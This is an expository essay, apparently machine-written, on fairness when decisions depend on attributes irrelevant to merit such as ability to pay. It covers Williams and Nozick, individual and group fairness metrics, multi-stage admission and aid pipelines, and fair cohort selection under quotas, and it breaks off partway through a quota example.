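# Fairness when decisions depend on irrelevant attributes such as ability to pay

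## Relevant and irrelevant attributes, and how fairness is measured

Many institutions select people on one criterion but must also consider a fact unrelated to it. A college, for example, may judge applicants purely on academic merit, but if it cannot fund every student who needs help, at some point it has to know who can pay. Ability to pay has no bearing on how well an applicant would do in a physics course, but it does affect whether an admitted applicant can enrol and how many other students the aid fund can still support. It is therefore a *non-qualifying attribute*, meaning one that affects the decision about a person but does not bear on how well the person qualifies.

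Hospitals, advertisers and agencies that place refugees face versions of the same problem. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento (2018) observed that a college acceptance may mean little without enough financial aid, and they showed that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. Under some budgets, no fair selection exists. Results like these depend on a view about which attributes are relevant, a question philosophers debated well before anyone formalized it.

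### Illness, money and the proper ground

Bernard Williams, in *The Idea of Equality* (1962, reprinted 2005), separated goods that answer a need, such as medical treatment, from goods that people earn by merit, such as a university education. Leaving preventive medicine aside, Williams took it to be a necessary truth that the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health. But in many societies treatment costs money, so the ill receive it only if they can pay. The inequality that matters is between the rich ill and the poor ill. Williams called this "an irrational state of affairs" because both groups have the same need, and that need is the ground for treatment, but only the rich receive it.

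An obvious objection is that this confuses what gives a person the right to treatment, which is illness, with the means of securing that right, which is money. Williams accepted the distinction but denied that it helped. If only rich and educated people can secure a fair trial, he argued, it "rings hollow" to insist that everybody has a right to one. So he wanted a reason for treating people differently to be relevant and also to actually govern what happens.

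Williams thought it a matter of logic that a certain need is a reason for receiving a certain good, but he conceded that people can reasonably disagree about which merits are reasons for receiving which kind of education. A defender of expensive private schools might say that their purpose is to maintain a tradition of leadership, and that the children of former pupils are best placed to maintain it. Williams answered that such disputes have limits, because education can rationally serve only a limited number of purposes, and so only a limited number of personal characteristics can count as grounds for receiving it.

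Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, rejected Williams's argument for allocating medical care by need. He read Williams as assuming that an activity has an internal goal (healing, in the case of medicine) and that this goal fixes the only proper way to allocate the activity. By the same reasoning, Nozick replied, barbers should presumably cut the hair of those who most need a haircut, and gardeners should go to the neediest lawns. If a barber who is saving up for tuition may instead serve the customers who tip well, why may a doctor not do the same? Nozick also imagined "schmoctoring", an activity just like doctoring except that its goal is to earn the practitioner money, and asked what reason Williams had given for allocating that by need. Without the appeal to internal goals, Nozick thought, all that remains is the claim that society should provide for everyone's important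 needs, and Williams had not argued for it. He also objected that Williams had ignored where the goods come from. Services are people's actions, and on Nozick's view people are entitled to decide whom they serve and on what grounds.

Paul Russell (1987), in *Nozick, Need and Charity*, granted that this objection works against the wording of Williams's argument but tried to defend Williams's conclusion. He argued that medical care differs from a haircut because people who go without it suffer serious harm, measured against some minimum standard of a decent life. Need should therefore govern the distribution of goods that meet *essential* needs, which excludes barbering. On the question of who pays, Russell held that people have a duty of charity, and that this duty limits what they are entitled to keep in the first place. The two sides disagree mainly about this last claim, which a follower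 of Nozick will reject.

Russell's repair applies only partly to colleges, since a place at a selective college is not obviously an essential need. Nozick's question about supply applies fully, because an aid fund is somebody's money, and calling wealth irrelevant to merit does not enlarge the fund. But Nozick also allowed that the demand to justify differences in treatment fits governments, where one central process deals with everyone and has no right to act on whim. A state admissions system looks a lot like that. A narrower version of Williams's point seems to survive in any case. If a college announces that it selects on merit, but money decides which of its equally able applicants attend, then merit does not determine who attends in the way the college claims.

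People who need a good more will pay more for it, but so will people with more money. *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (Weitzman 1977) compares prices with equal rations. In Martin Weitzman's model, a person buys A − Bλp + ε units at price p, where A and B are constants, ε is how far the person's need lies above or below the average, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that person, which is more for the poor. Take A = 10, B = 1, p = 4 and two people with the same need (ε = 0). The richer one, with λ = 0.5, buys 8 units and the poorer one, with λ = 1.5, buys 4. A seller who saw only the purchases would conclude that the richer buyer needed the good twice as much. Equal rations avoid this error but ignore real differences in need. Weitzman measured each method by its average squared error against the distribution that would result if everyone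 had the same income, and found that prices do better when the variance of ε exceeds B²p² times the variance of λ, with p at the market-clearing level. Prices therefore work better when needs vary a lot and incomes are fairly equal, and rationing works better in the opposite case. The model leaves out what happens to the money that buyers pay, which Weitzman admitted might be the most important consideration.

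### Individual fairness

A *task* is a decision that gives each person an outcome, such as admission or an aid award. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the old principle that like cases deserve like treatment and turned it into a condition that one can check with arithmetic. Each task comes with a *task metric* D, which assigns every pair of people a number from 0 to 1 for how different they are for the purposes of that task. Two applicants at distance 0 are interchangeable as far as the task goes, and two at distance 1 could hardly be less alike. Write p_u for the probability that person u receives the good outcome. The decision is *individually fair* if, for every pair of people u and v,

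|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

So the chances of two people may differ by no more than the people themselves do.

The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example that fits the college well. Two applicants, u and v, come from the same high school and have similar grades and test scores, but v's family is less wealthy. Wealth is not relevant to who deserves admission, so the metric excludes it, and the distance between the two applicants is about 0.01. An admissions program that learned the college's preference for wealthy families from past decisions gives u a score of 0.9 and v a score of 0.7. If the scores are read as chances of admission, the gap is 0.2, about twenty times what the metric allows. Because the condition limits only the gap, the college could meet it by raising v to 0.89, lowering u to 0.71, or giving both applicants 0.8 or even 0.1.

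Although a college ultimately accepts or rejects each applicant, the approach uses probabilities of admission because a sharp cutoff almost always breaks the rule. Someone just above the line gets in with probability 1 and someone just below it with probability 0, although the two may be nearly identical. If neighbouring applicants are 0.01 apart, the chance of admission can rise by at most 0.01 from one to the next, so going from certain rejection to certain admission takes at least a hundred steps. For applicants in between, the college has to run something like a weighted lottery. Some people count this against the whole approach. Fleisher cites work by Johnson and Jordan, who object that a very similar rule in law would forbid fixed age limits such as a minimum driving age.

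When a task has more than two outcomes, a standard way to compare two people is to add up the differences in their chances of each outcome and halve the total. Suppose one student has a 0.5 chance of a full scholarship, 0.3 of a half scholarship and 0.2 of nothing, and another has chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2, so the gap is 0.1. The awards are fair to this pair if the students are at least 0.1 apart.

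Many decision rules satisfy the condition under any given metric. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice among them to the decision maker, who assigns a loss to each outcome for each person and then looks for the individually fair rule with the lowest expected loss. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. One lender may want to advertise to people with poor credit and another to people with good credit, and both can use the same metric of creditworthiness, as long as neither treats two people differently when they are the same under the metric.

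### Group fairness, and what counts as a permitted factor

*Group fairness* compares averages across groups, and an auditor can measure it from records without any metric. Its simplest form is statistical parity, which requires the people selected to have the same make-up as the population they come from. Dwork and colleagues thought this was clearly too weak. Fleisher illustrates their worry with a college that vets majority applicants carefully but picks minority applicants at random. The numbers come out proportional, but hard-working minority applicants who are not picked have good reason to complain.

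Most later definitions therefore compare groups only among people who are alike in some permitted respect. Dwork and Ilvento use a general form, *conditional parity*, which they take from Ritov and colleagues. Let a be a person's group and z the person's qualifications. A decision satisfies conditional parity if

Pr[outcome | a, z] = Pr[outcome | a′, z]

for any two groups a and a′ and every value of z. In words, once you know someone's qualifications, learning the group as well does not change the odds. *Equal opportunity* is the best-known special case: people who qualify have the same chance of selection in every group.

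Whether a decision counts as fair depends on which attributes z includes. Suppose that 100 qualified applicants come from the north of a country and 100 from the south, and that 80 of the northerners but only 20 of the southerners can pay. The college admits 90 per cent of the qualified applicants who can pay and 10 per cent of those who cannot, so it admits 74 northerners and 26 southerners. If z is academic qualification alone, the college fails badly, because it admits 74 per cent of qualified northerners and only 26 per cent of qualified southerners. If z also includes ability to pay, the same admissions count as fair, because the college admits northerners and southerners at the same rate among those who can pay and among those who cannot.

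The problem is worse if the groups being compared are the rich and the poor. Once income is part of z, each value of z contains people from only one group, so there is nobody to compare them with and parity holds trivially. It is also not always obvious whether income belongs in z. Dwork and Ilvento mention socio-economic status as an example of a protected attribute and willingness to buy an item as an example of a qualification in advertising, but the two are surely correlated.

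Williams had described the same manoeuvre without the notation. In his example, a society has a prestigious warrior class that has always recruited from a few wealthy families. Reformers open it to everyone through a contest of strength, but the wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors because the poor are too undernourished to win. There is perfect parity conditional on strength, and the wealthy can truthfully say that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor. Williams thought this defence feeble because everyone knows why the poor are weak and that something could be done about it.

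Individual fairness does not prevent this. A college's merit metric might leave out wealth, but poor applicants may still have lower scores because they went to weaker schools. Rich and poor applicants can then be admitted at different rates even though every pair of applicants passes the test. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest difference in admission rates an individually fair rule can produce is the Earthmover distance between the two groups. This is the average distance within pairs when members of one group are matched with members of the other to make that average as small as possible. If merit has the same distribution among rich and poor, the distance is zero and the rates must match. If each poor applicant is 0.1 below a rich counterpart on a single scale of merit, the rates can differ by as much as 10 percentage points.

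Reuben Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle in cases like this. When the two measures disagree, people are usually making different, unstated assumptions about what the decision is for and where the unfairness comes from. That seems right for the college, where the disagreement is about the scores. Someone who takes the lower scores at face value will be content with the individual test, while someone who blames the schools for them will want a correction for groups.

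### Objections to individual fairness

The most common complaint is the practical one that somebody has to supply the metric, and nobody has one. Dwork and colleagues called this one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They proposed that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should reflect society's best current approximation to the truth and be public and open to revision. Binns thinks the difficulty has arguably held back practical use since. Even a complete table of distances between last year's applicants would not cover this year's. Researchers have tried to get around this by learning a metric, either from the data (by sorting people into clusters, for instance) or from a panel of experts who compare pairs of candidates.

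Fleisher doubts that panels solve the problem. Averaging many judgments removes random errors, but if most panel members share a bias, a larger panel will only reproduce it more reliably. A panel that has always associated polish with ability may well rate the richer of two equally able applicants as stronger, which would unintentionally build wealth into the metric. Fleisher proposes using group measures alongside the learned metric, since a bias that is invisible in any one pair of applicants can show up in the totals.

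A deeper objection, from Fleisher, is that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because one needs to know what is fair before one can build the metric. Consider a white applicant with a test score of 1400 and a black applicant with 1250. A university that adjusts for biased tests and unequal access to test preparation will count them as close. Another university might use race to predict success, and predict it accurately because racism on its own campus lowers black students' results. Each can write a metric under which its decisions are individually fair. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives an example about salaries. An employer who sets out to hire people likely to accept a low salary only has to treat alike those who are equally sensitive to pay. By the same reasoning, a college could declare that its task is to enrol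 students who pay, and ability to pay would become a qualification.

The best reply is to drop the claim that this approach defines fairness and keep it as a tool. Once people have made the moral judgments, a metric records them in one place, and the inequality shows which pairs of people the decision maker has treated inconsistently with those judgments. This is very useful in the college's case, because many colleges would publicly endorse the key judgment that wealth is no part of merit. The approach does assume that the judgments fit on a single scale. Fleisher argues that some values have no common measure, so no correct metric exists for a task that depends on them. This is less of a problem for a college that ranks applicants on academic work alone than for one that also weighs musical talent against years of caring for a sick parent.

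Similar treatment can also be uniformly bad. Fleisher imagines an admissions system that rejects everybody. It treats all applicants identically, so it is individually fair under any metric, but it denies capable students the chance of an education for no reason. In another of Fleisher's cases, the designers of a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending raise everyone's score by the same large amount. Similar treatment is therefore at most a necessary condition for fairness. Fleisher knows of no reply that would show it is *sufficient*, and doubts that there could be one.

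Dwork and colleagues noted that treating everyone identically always satisfies their condition, so they pair it with the decision maker's own interests. A college wants students, so it will not choose to reject them all. This helps only when treating people harshly goes against the decision maker's interests. A college saves money by awarding no financial aid, and doing so still meets the condition for fairness.

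## Admission followed by a limited aid fund

A student can attend a college only if the college admits them and they can pay. Separate offices with different aims often handle admission and financial aid. The admissions office may want the strongest applicants and ignore their ability to pay (*need-blind* admission), while the aid office may want to use a fixed budget to help as many students as possible attend.

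Dwork and Ilvento illustrate the problem with ten admitted students who have identical academic qualifications. Two have family money or a private scholarship, five need aid worth 25 per cent of tuition, and three need all of it. The aid office cannot fund everyone, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability p. Every student has the same chance of aid, which the office might well consider fair, but the two with money will attend regardless and the other eight will attend only with probability p.

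Dwork and Ilvento leave p open, but suppose the office spends, on average, exactly what the students need, which is 5 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 = 4.25 tuitions. If each of the ten has probability p of receiving a full package, then 10p = 4.25 and p = 0.425. Two students attend for certain and eight attend with probability 0.425, so an average of 5.4 students attend. The same money would let all ten attend if the office gave each student exactly the amount they lacked. On average, the lottery wastes 0.85 of a tuition on the two students who need nothing, and about 1.6 tuitions on aid to the five beyond the quarter each of them lacks.

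So the aid office has to consider students' ability to pay to keep it from determining who attends, because attendance still depends on ability to pay when the office ignores it, as in the lottery.

Suppose the fund holds only half as much, 2.125 tuitions. If academic qualification is all that should matter, the ten students are at distance 0 from one another and must all have the same chance of attending. The money covers half of the total need, so that chance is 0.5 and the college can expect five students. A college that only wanted to fill seats could expect 7.875 students by enrolling the two who need nothing, spending 1.25 tuitions on the five who need a quarter of tuition, and using the remaining 0.875 on the three who need full tuition.

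| Policy | Money spent (tuitions) | Chance for the two with means | Chance for the five needing a quarter | Chance for the three needing everything | Expected students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for full packages | 4.25 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 5.4 |
| Aid matched to need | 4.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal chances | 2.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Most students | 2.125 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 7.875 |

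The *price of fairness*, which is the best result attainable without the fairness rule divided by the best attainable with it, is therefore 7.875 / 5, or about 1.6. Part of this price looks perverse, because the college has to turn away each of the two students with means half the time to bring their chances down to 0.5, which saves no money and helps nobody else. It may even hurt if the college relies on tuition from full payers. Each 0.1 of difference the college allows between the chances of equally able students adds about 0.4 to the expected number of students, up to 7.875 at a gap of 0.71.

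### AND fairness

Dwork and Ilvento call the requirement that the ten students' case violates *AND fairness*. Several tasks each have their own metric, and a person gets the final result only by succeeding in all of them. A separate *outcome metric* D_O says how different two people are for the purposes of that final result. With two independent stages, let p_u be person u's chance of admission and q_u the chance of being able to pay. AND fairness requires that, for every pair u and v,

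|p_u q_u − p_v q_v| ≤ D_O(u, v).

Dwork and Ilvento proved that making each stage fair is not enough to secure this. Take a pair of people whose distances under two of the tasks are both above zero and at least as large as their distance under the outcome metric. Then there are decisions for the two tasks, each individually fair, that break AND fairness in combination. (The outcome distance also has to be below 1, since a distance of 1 permits any gap.)

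The proof has two cases. In the first, one task allows a larger gap than the outcome metric does, say 0.5 for aid against 0.2 for attending. The aid office can then give u a 0.9 chance of aid and v a 0.4 chance. If admissions accepts both, their chances of attending differ by 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 allowed.

In the other case, all three distances equal the same number d. Let admissions give v a chance of p_v and u a chance of p_v + d, and let the aid office give u a chance of 1 and v a chance of 1 − d. Each office stays exactly within its limit. The final gap is

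(p_v + d) × 1 − p_v × (1 − d) = d(1 + p_v),

which is larger than d whenever v has any chance of admission at all. For example, with admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 and aid chances of 1.0 and 0.8, both gaps are 0.2. But u attends with probability 0.9 and v with probability 0.56, so the final gap is 0.34.

This covers only two people, but each office must also treat everyone else fairly, and Dwork and Ilvento showed that it always can. The office adds the other applicants one at a time, giving each newcomer the same chance as their nearest neighbour on the list and then adjusting it until it is close enough to the chances of everyone already there. Because of the triangle inequality (the direct distance between two people is never more than the distance by way of a third), an adjustment that makes one pair's chances close enough never pushes another pair's too far apart.

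The theorem shows only that some combinations of fair decisions are unfair. The final gap cannot exceed the sum of the gaps at the two stages, so the result would be fair if each office kept its gap within half of the outcome distance. This does not help the ten students, because their outcome distance is zero. Gaps that run in opposite directions can also offset each other. If u has the better chance of admission (0.9 against 0.7) but v has the better chance of aid (1.0 against 0.8), they attend with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.70, a gap of only 0.02. For the same reason, a component that is unfair on its own can make the whole system fairer.

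Individual fairness limits the size of a gap but not its direction, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. Räz (2022) proved in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that one can take a fair set of scores, reverse the order of everyone within a chosen range, shift the scores above that range down to match, and still satisfy the condition. If one group is concentrated in the range, its weaker members then outrank its stronger ones. An aid office could do something similar without failing an audit of its own decisions, and the damage would depend on the earlier admissions decisions.

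Longer chains can be less fair. Suppose one person passes each stage with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. The gap between their chances of passing every stage grows from 0.4 with one stage to 0.60 with three. It then shrinks, but only because the first person also becomes less likely to get through, and it stays above 0.4 through the eighth stage.

Group measures have the same weakness. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) shows that in a process with several stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire, every stage can satisfy a slightly relaxed form of equal opportunity while the whole process does not. It also identifies circumstances in which the whole process does. Dwork and Ilvento make a related point with numbers that illustrate the problem. Everyone in group B passes each stage with probability 0.75, while half of group A passes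 with probability 1 and the other half with probability 0.5. Both groups average 0.75 at a single stage, but after two stages group B's rate is 0.56 and group A's is 0.63. An auditor who tested each stage only on the full list of applicants would miss this difference.

Dwork and Ilvento thought these results roughly matched intuition. They wrote that fairness may be hard to guarantee where a decision requires "consideration of 'irrelevant' attributes for the task (such as ability to pay tuition)". Whether an attribute is irrelevant depends on the outcome metric, which somebody has to choose.

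### Who chooses the outcome metric

Dwork and Ilvento suggest academic qualification as the metric for attending college, and it is also the natural metric for admissions. For buying a home, which takes both a loan and a willing seller, they think the right metric may match neither stage's metric. Nobody is obviously responsible for the final result. The admissions office answers for admissions and the aid office for aid, and each can truthfully say that it treated similar people similarly.

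Dwork and colleagues (2011) called their own approach "local" for this reason, citing the economist H. Peyton Young's remark that no equivalent of the market's invisible hand turns many small just decisions into a just whole. Calsamiglia was more hopeful in *Decentralizing Equality of Opportunity* (2009), which defines equality of opportunity to mean that people's well-being does not depend on irrelevant characteristics they did not choose. Calsamiglia found that separate policymakers can achieve this together if each controls for effort within their own problem, and that under some conditions each must reward equal effort equally. This requirement is stricter than the overall goal. The college's case also looks harder because attendance depends partly on the family's own money, which no office allocates.

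Whoever is in charge still needs a metric. Ilvento, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), proposed building it from the judgments of a qualified, fair-minded "human fairness arbiter". The arbiter answers a limited number of questions about how similar people are to a few representative individuals, and the method extends the answers to people the arbiter has never seen. This saves a lot of work but leaves open who the arbiter should be. A dean of admissions and a head of financial aid could both be fair-minded yet give different distances for the same two students, because they have different tasks in mind. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that the similarity of two people is itself an "essentially contested construct", with several reasonable meanings that depend on context. It criticises research on individual fairness for playing this down, for example by appealing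 to a metric that society has agreed on.

A college can make its aid lottery count as fair by redefining its task as enrolling students who pay. If it puts students with and without money at a distance of 0.6, the lottery's gap of 0.575 is allowed. Räz proved an extreme case, in which every possible decision rule is individually fair if the data are detailed enough to identify each person uniquely and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1.

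This is mathematically correct, and no theorem about composition can rule it out. But a fairly simple test of whether ability to pay belongs in the outcome metric is to ask what would happen if the fund grew. If a donor gave the college 4.25 tuitions, all ten students could attend, and it would be strange for the two richer ones to complain that the college was now treating unlike people alike. A donation to the college would not, however, make a weak physics student strong. A difference between applicants that disappears when the budget grows seems to reflect the budget rather than how well the applicants qualify. A college can still decide that it cannot afford equal chances, but it should then say that its process is unfair by its own standard, and by how much, instead of changing the standard so that the process meets it. A public metric would at least make such a change visible.

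### Application fees and the number of applications

Ability to pay can matter before any college reads an application. Most students apply to several colleges and mainly need one of them to say yes. Dwork and Ilvento call the matching requirement *OR fairness*: the chances of two people getting at least one acceptance may differ by no more than their distance under the metric. If the colleges decide independently, with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one acceptance is

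1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

Two equally qualified students might each have a 0.3 chance of admission at any college. One can afford only one application fee, so her chance of getting in somewhere is 0.3. The other applies to five colleges, so his chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Every college treats them identically, but their chances differ by 0.53. Dwork and Ilvento mention better college counselling and more free time as other reasons why some students apply more widely.

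Waiving fees would help with this but would not guarantee OR fairness. Even if everyone applies to the same colleges, two somewhat different people's chances of getting in somewhere can end up further apart than they should. If one applicant has a 0.5 chance at each of two colleges and another has a 0.01 chance at each, their chances of at least one acceptance are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap grows from 0.49 to 0.73. In general, if two applicants have chances p_u and p_v at each of two colleges, applying to both multiplies the gap by 2 − p_u − p_v, which is more than 1 when p_u + p_v is less than 1. With very many applications, the gap closes again because nearly everyone gets in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento are therefore more concerned about college applications, where five or ten is typical, than about advertising, where the same person may see many opportunities.

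They also found a condition that prevents the problem. If a set of colleges is already OR-fair and gives every applicant at least an even chance of one or more acceptances, adding another fair college that accepts each applicant with probability at least one half keeps the system fair. Selective colleges do not accept half their applicants, but one can treat several as a single unit. Five colleges that each accept a student with probability 0.3 count together as one with probability 0.83. The unit must be fair as a whole and give even the weakest applicant at least a one-half chance, which is hard for a group of selective colleges to do.

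A student who needs aid can attend only if at least one college offers both a place and enough money. Suppose every college admits equally qualified students with probability 0.3 and funds those it admits with probability 0.425, as in the lottery. A student with means who applies to five colleges can attend at least one with probability 0.83. An equally qualified student who needs aid has a chance of 0.1275 at each college, which comes to 0.49 over five applications but only 0.13 if the student can afford just one. These figures assume that the colleges decide independently. Real colleges read the same transcript and often the same essay, so a student rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others, and extra applications improve the student's chances by less than these figures show.

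### Selection followed by scoring

The offices so far decide about each person separately, which is unrealistic when the fund is limited, because how much aid one student can get depends on who else the college admitted. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) studied this dependence in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*. The first step, *cohort selection*, chooses a fixed number of people from a pool, so selecting one person leaves fewer places for the others. A later step gives each selected person a score, such as a bonus or a chance of promotion, which may depend on who else is in the group. Both steps use the same metric, and the scoring has to be fair only among members of the same group.

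This allows equally qualified people to fare very differently. In one of their examples, each team of five divides 100 units of bonus money, with larger shares for better-qualified members. Alice, whose qualification is 0.8, is on a strong team with another member at 0.8 and gets 35. Frank, also at 0.8, works with weaker colleagues and gets 57. George, at 0.6, gets 36, while Bob, at 0.7 on the strong team, gets 25. The division within each team is still fair. The same would happen to students if every department had its own fixed scholarship fund.

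A company can harm minority employees while trying to help them. If it has trouble keeping them, it might hire talented minority candidates into the same teams so that they can support one another. They then compete with one another for bonuses and promotions and get fewer than equally talented colleagues on other teams. If the company instead spreads them out among weaker colleagues, they lose under any scheme that pays everyone according to the team's average. A malicious company could do either on purpose. It could also give the teams the same average quality but put each minority member next to a slightly stronger majority member, which an audit of team averages would not reveal.

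Whether admission and aid are fair together can depend on whether the comparison includes applicants who were never admitted. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1 and each has a 0.1 chance of admission. Once admitted, one would get aid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Their overall chances of admission with aid are 0.09 and 0.01, and the gap of 0.08 passes because it is smaller than their distance. Among admitted students the gap is 0.8, which fails. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan call the first comparison *unconditional* and the second *conditional*. They think the unconditional view may suit steps that follow each other quickly, and the conditional view may matter more when the award comes long after selection. Admitted students will probably compare their aid letters with one another's, which favours the conditional view here.

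Two people can also have the same average chance but different degrees of certainty. One job candidate might always receive an offer with a 70 per cent chance of promotion, while an equally good candidate receives an offer with guaranteed promotion 70 per cent of the time and an offer with no chance of promotion otherwise. Only the second candidate knows, when accepting the job, whether they will be promoted. The strictest version of the requirement therefore compares the whole distribution of scores that each person might get.

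The conditions for success start from a policy, which limits how far apart the later step's scores may be for any two combinations of a person and a group. For two people, u and v, the groups that either could join can be sorted into clusters within which no permitted scoring rule separates u and v by more than their distance. If the selection step is fair and gives u and v similar chances of landing in each cluster, the whole process is fair, up to a constant factor, under any permitted scoring rule. An employer can therefore change its pay scheme after hiring, as long as the new scheme stays within the limit. For some broad families of scoring rules, the condition is also provably necessary.

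How hard this is to satisfy depends on the scoring:

- If a person's score ignores the rest of the group, any fair selection works.
- If replacing one member with a similar person barely changes the score for that position, selection can work as follows. Give each applicant a weight, with similar weights for similar people, and flip a coin for each one that comes up heads with that probability. If at least k people get heads, pick k of them at random, and otherwise start again. This satisfies even the conditional view, under mild assumptions.
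- If scores depend only on how many people of each quality level are in the group, the selector can fix those numbers first and then choose fairly within each level. The share it takes from each level has to be similar for levels that are close in quality.

A merit scholarship can meet these conditions because it rewards the same qualities as admission, but need-based aid from a limited fund mostly cannot. If an equally able student without money takes the place of an admitted student with money, the newcomer may be unable to attend, even though the academic distance between the two is zero. The fund also has less left for everyone else. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan assumed one metric throughout and left open the case of different metrics at different stages, which is the situation when need-based aid follows admission.

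### Tracing the gap to a stage

Later work has looked more at the information available at each stage. *From Models to Systems* (2024), a study of recommender systems, argues that an early filter can be a bottleneck for fairness because it runs without regard to the goals of later stages. An admissions office that never sees the aid budget is in a similar position. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) addresses a related gap in the records, where the decision maker learns something new at each stage but only about the people still being considered. A college that asks only admitted students for detailed financial forms would have no such data on anyone it rejected, so a rule fitted to last year's forms may not suit the wider pool of applicants.

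If the records exist, one can split a final gap into the parts that arise at each stage. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) does this for hiring systems in which several AI agents, playing roles such as hiring manager and HR director, discuss candidates in two stages. It measures the difference between groups in passing the first stage and, separately, the difference in getting from there to the end. For the ten students, the gap at admission would be zero, and the entire difference of 0.575 would appear at payment. The college would then know to change its aid rule rather than its admissions process.

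Often the records do not exist. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the seven-stage hiring process of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The agency's analysts drew up shortlists without documented criteria and did not record why they excluded particular people. The agency also kept no record of who made up the excluded pool. Employers did not report the results of their interviews and hiring to the agency, so the auditors could not check whether equally qualified candidates had equal chances of getting a job.

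## A class that must include enough students who pay full tuition

The shortage of money affected the ten students in the earlier example only after the college had admitted them. A college can guard against such a shortage by admitting enough students in each class who can pay. Dwork and Ilvento mention a college that needs at least half of its students to pay full tuition to cover its operating costs. Ability to pay then becomes part of the admissions decision, as a quota.

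This problem is called *constrained cohort selection*. The college must choose exactly n people, at least a share p of them must come from group A, and any two applicants' chances of admission must still differ by no more than the distance between them. Here A is the applicants who can pay full tuition and B is everyone else. The fixed number of places causes no trouble by itself, but the quota often does.

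### Filling a fixed number of places

Suppose a college has an individually fair rule that gives each applicant u a chance p_u of admission. If it flips a separate weighted coin for each applicant, it might admit 530 students one year and 570 the next. *PermuteThenClassify*, a procedure from Dwork and Ilvento, uses the same coins but always fills exactly n places:

1. Put all the applicants in a random order.
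2. Go down the list and flip each applicant's coin, admitting those who get heads.
3. Stop once n people are in.
4. If the number of applicants left ever equals the number of places left, admit all of them without flipping.

Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2022), in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, try this on an example with two places and three candidates, whose chances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the two weaker candidates come first in the random order. If the first one's coin lands tails, the other two candidates both get in. If it lands heads, the second one's coin decides whether that candidate or the strong one takes the last place, so the strong candidate can miss out. Over all six orders, the strong candidate gets in with probability 0.92 and each of the others with probability 0.54, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.375.

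The gap between two applicants u and v can never grow. Each order can be paired with the one in which u and v have swapped positions. The two orders are equally likely, so it is enough to compare u's chance in one with v's chance in the other, where v holds the position u had. If that position is the earlier of the two, the same people came before it in both orders, and the only difference is whose coin the college flips. (Under step 4 it flips no coin, so there is no difference.) If it is the later position, the other person's coin has already affected how many places remain, but Dwork and Ilvento checked that the chances still differ by at most |p_u − p_v|. Averaging over all the orders gives the result.

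The college has to choose sensible odds for the coins. If there are 1,000 applicants for 100 places and the coins would admit only 20 people on average, the procedure goes through about 918 applicants, admits about 18 of them, and gives the remaining 82 or so places to whoever happens to be at the end of the list.

Dwork and Ilvento proposed *weighted sampling* to avoid this. It gives every possible class of n people a weight equal to the sum of its members' chances, and then draws one class with probability proportional to its weight. This is fair as long as the chances in the pool add up to at least 1. They expected it to produce better classes than PermuteThenClassify, since better classes have better odds, but for large pools that seems to be wrong. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan later worked out what chance each applicant ends up with:

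(p_u / S) × (N − n)/(N − 1) + (n − 1)/(N − 1),

where N is the number of applicants and S is the sum of their original chances. Take 1,000 applicants, 100 places and S = 100. An applicant whose original chance was 1 gets in with probability 0.108, and one whose original chance was 0 gets in with probability 0.099. This is almost a plain lottery. In fact, weighted sampling is equivalent to choosing one student by a weighted draw and the other 99 by lot.

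Bairaktari and colleagues found the best fair method when a class's value is the sum of its members' scores and the scores are the original chances. If the scores add up to less than n, the college raises everyone's score by the same amount, up to a maximum of 1, so that the total reaches n. If they add up to more, it lowers everyone's score by the same amount, down to a minimum of 0. Equal changes don't affect the gaps between scores, and the limits can only narrow them. For the three candidates, the scores already add up to 2, so the strong candidate always gets in and the other two have equal chances of taking the second place.

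The college then needs a draw that gives each applicant the right chance and fills exactly n places. It can take two applicants at a time, with chances a and b. If a + b is 1 or less, one of them receives the combined chance and the other drops out, with odds of a to b that the first applicant is the one who receives it. If a + b is more than 1, one of them gets a certain place and the other keeps the remaining chance of a + b − 1. With the right odds, each step leaves everyone's overall chance unchanged, and at the end exactly n people have a place.

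Fairness still lowers the expected total score of the students selected, and can lower it further when a candidate improves. In another of the paper's examples, four candidates with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 compete for two places, and the best fair selection has an expected total score of 1.3175. If the weakest candidate improves to 0.3, the best total falls to 1.2975. The college now has to treat the two weakest candidates alike, and the extra chance this gives the improved one comes from the other three.

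### A quota with too few payers

Now suppose 100 applicants can pay full tuition and 500 cannot. Each payer has five exact academic equals among the 500. The college has 200 places and needs half of those places to go to payers. Since there are only 100 payers, it must admit them all. The other 500 applicants share the remaining 100 places, so their average chance is 1/5.

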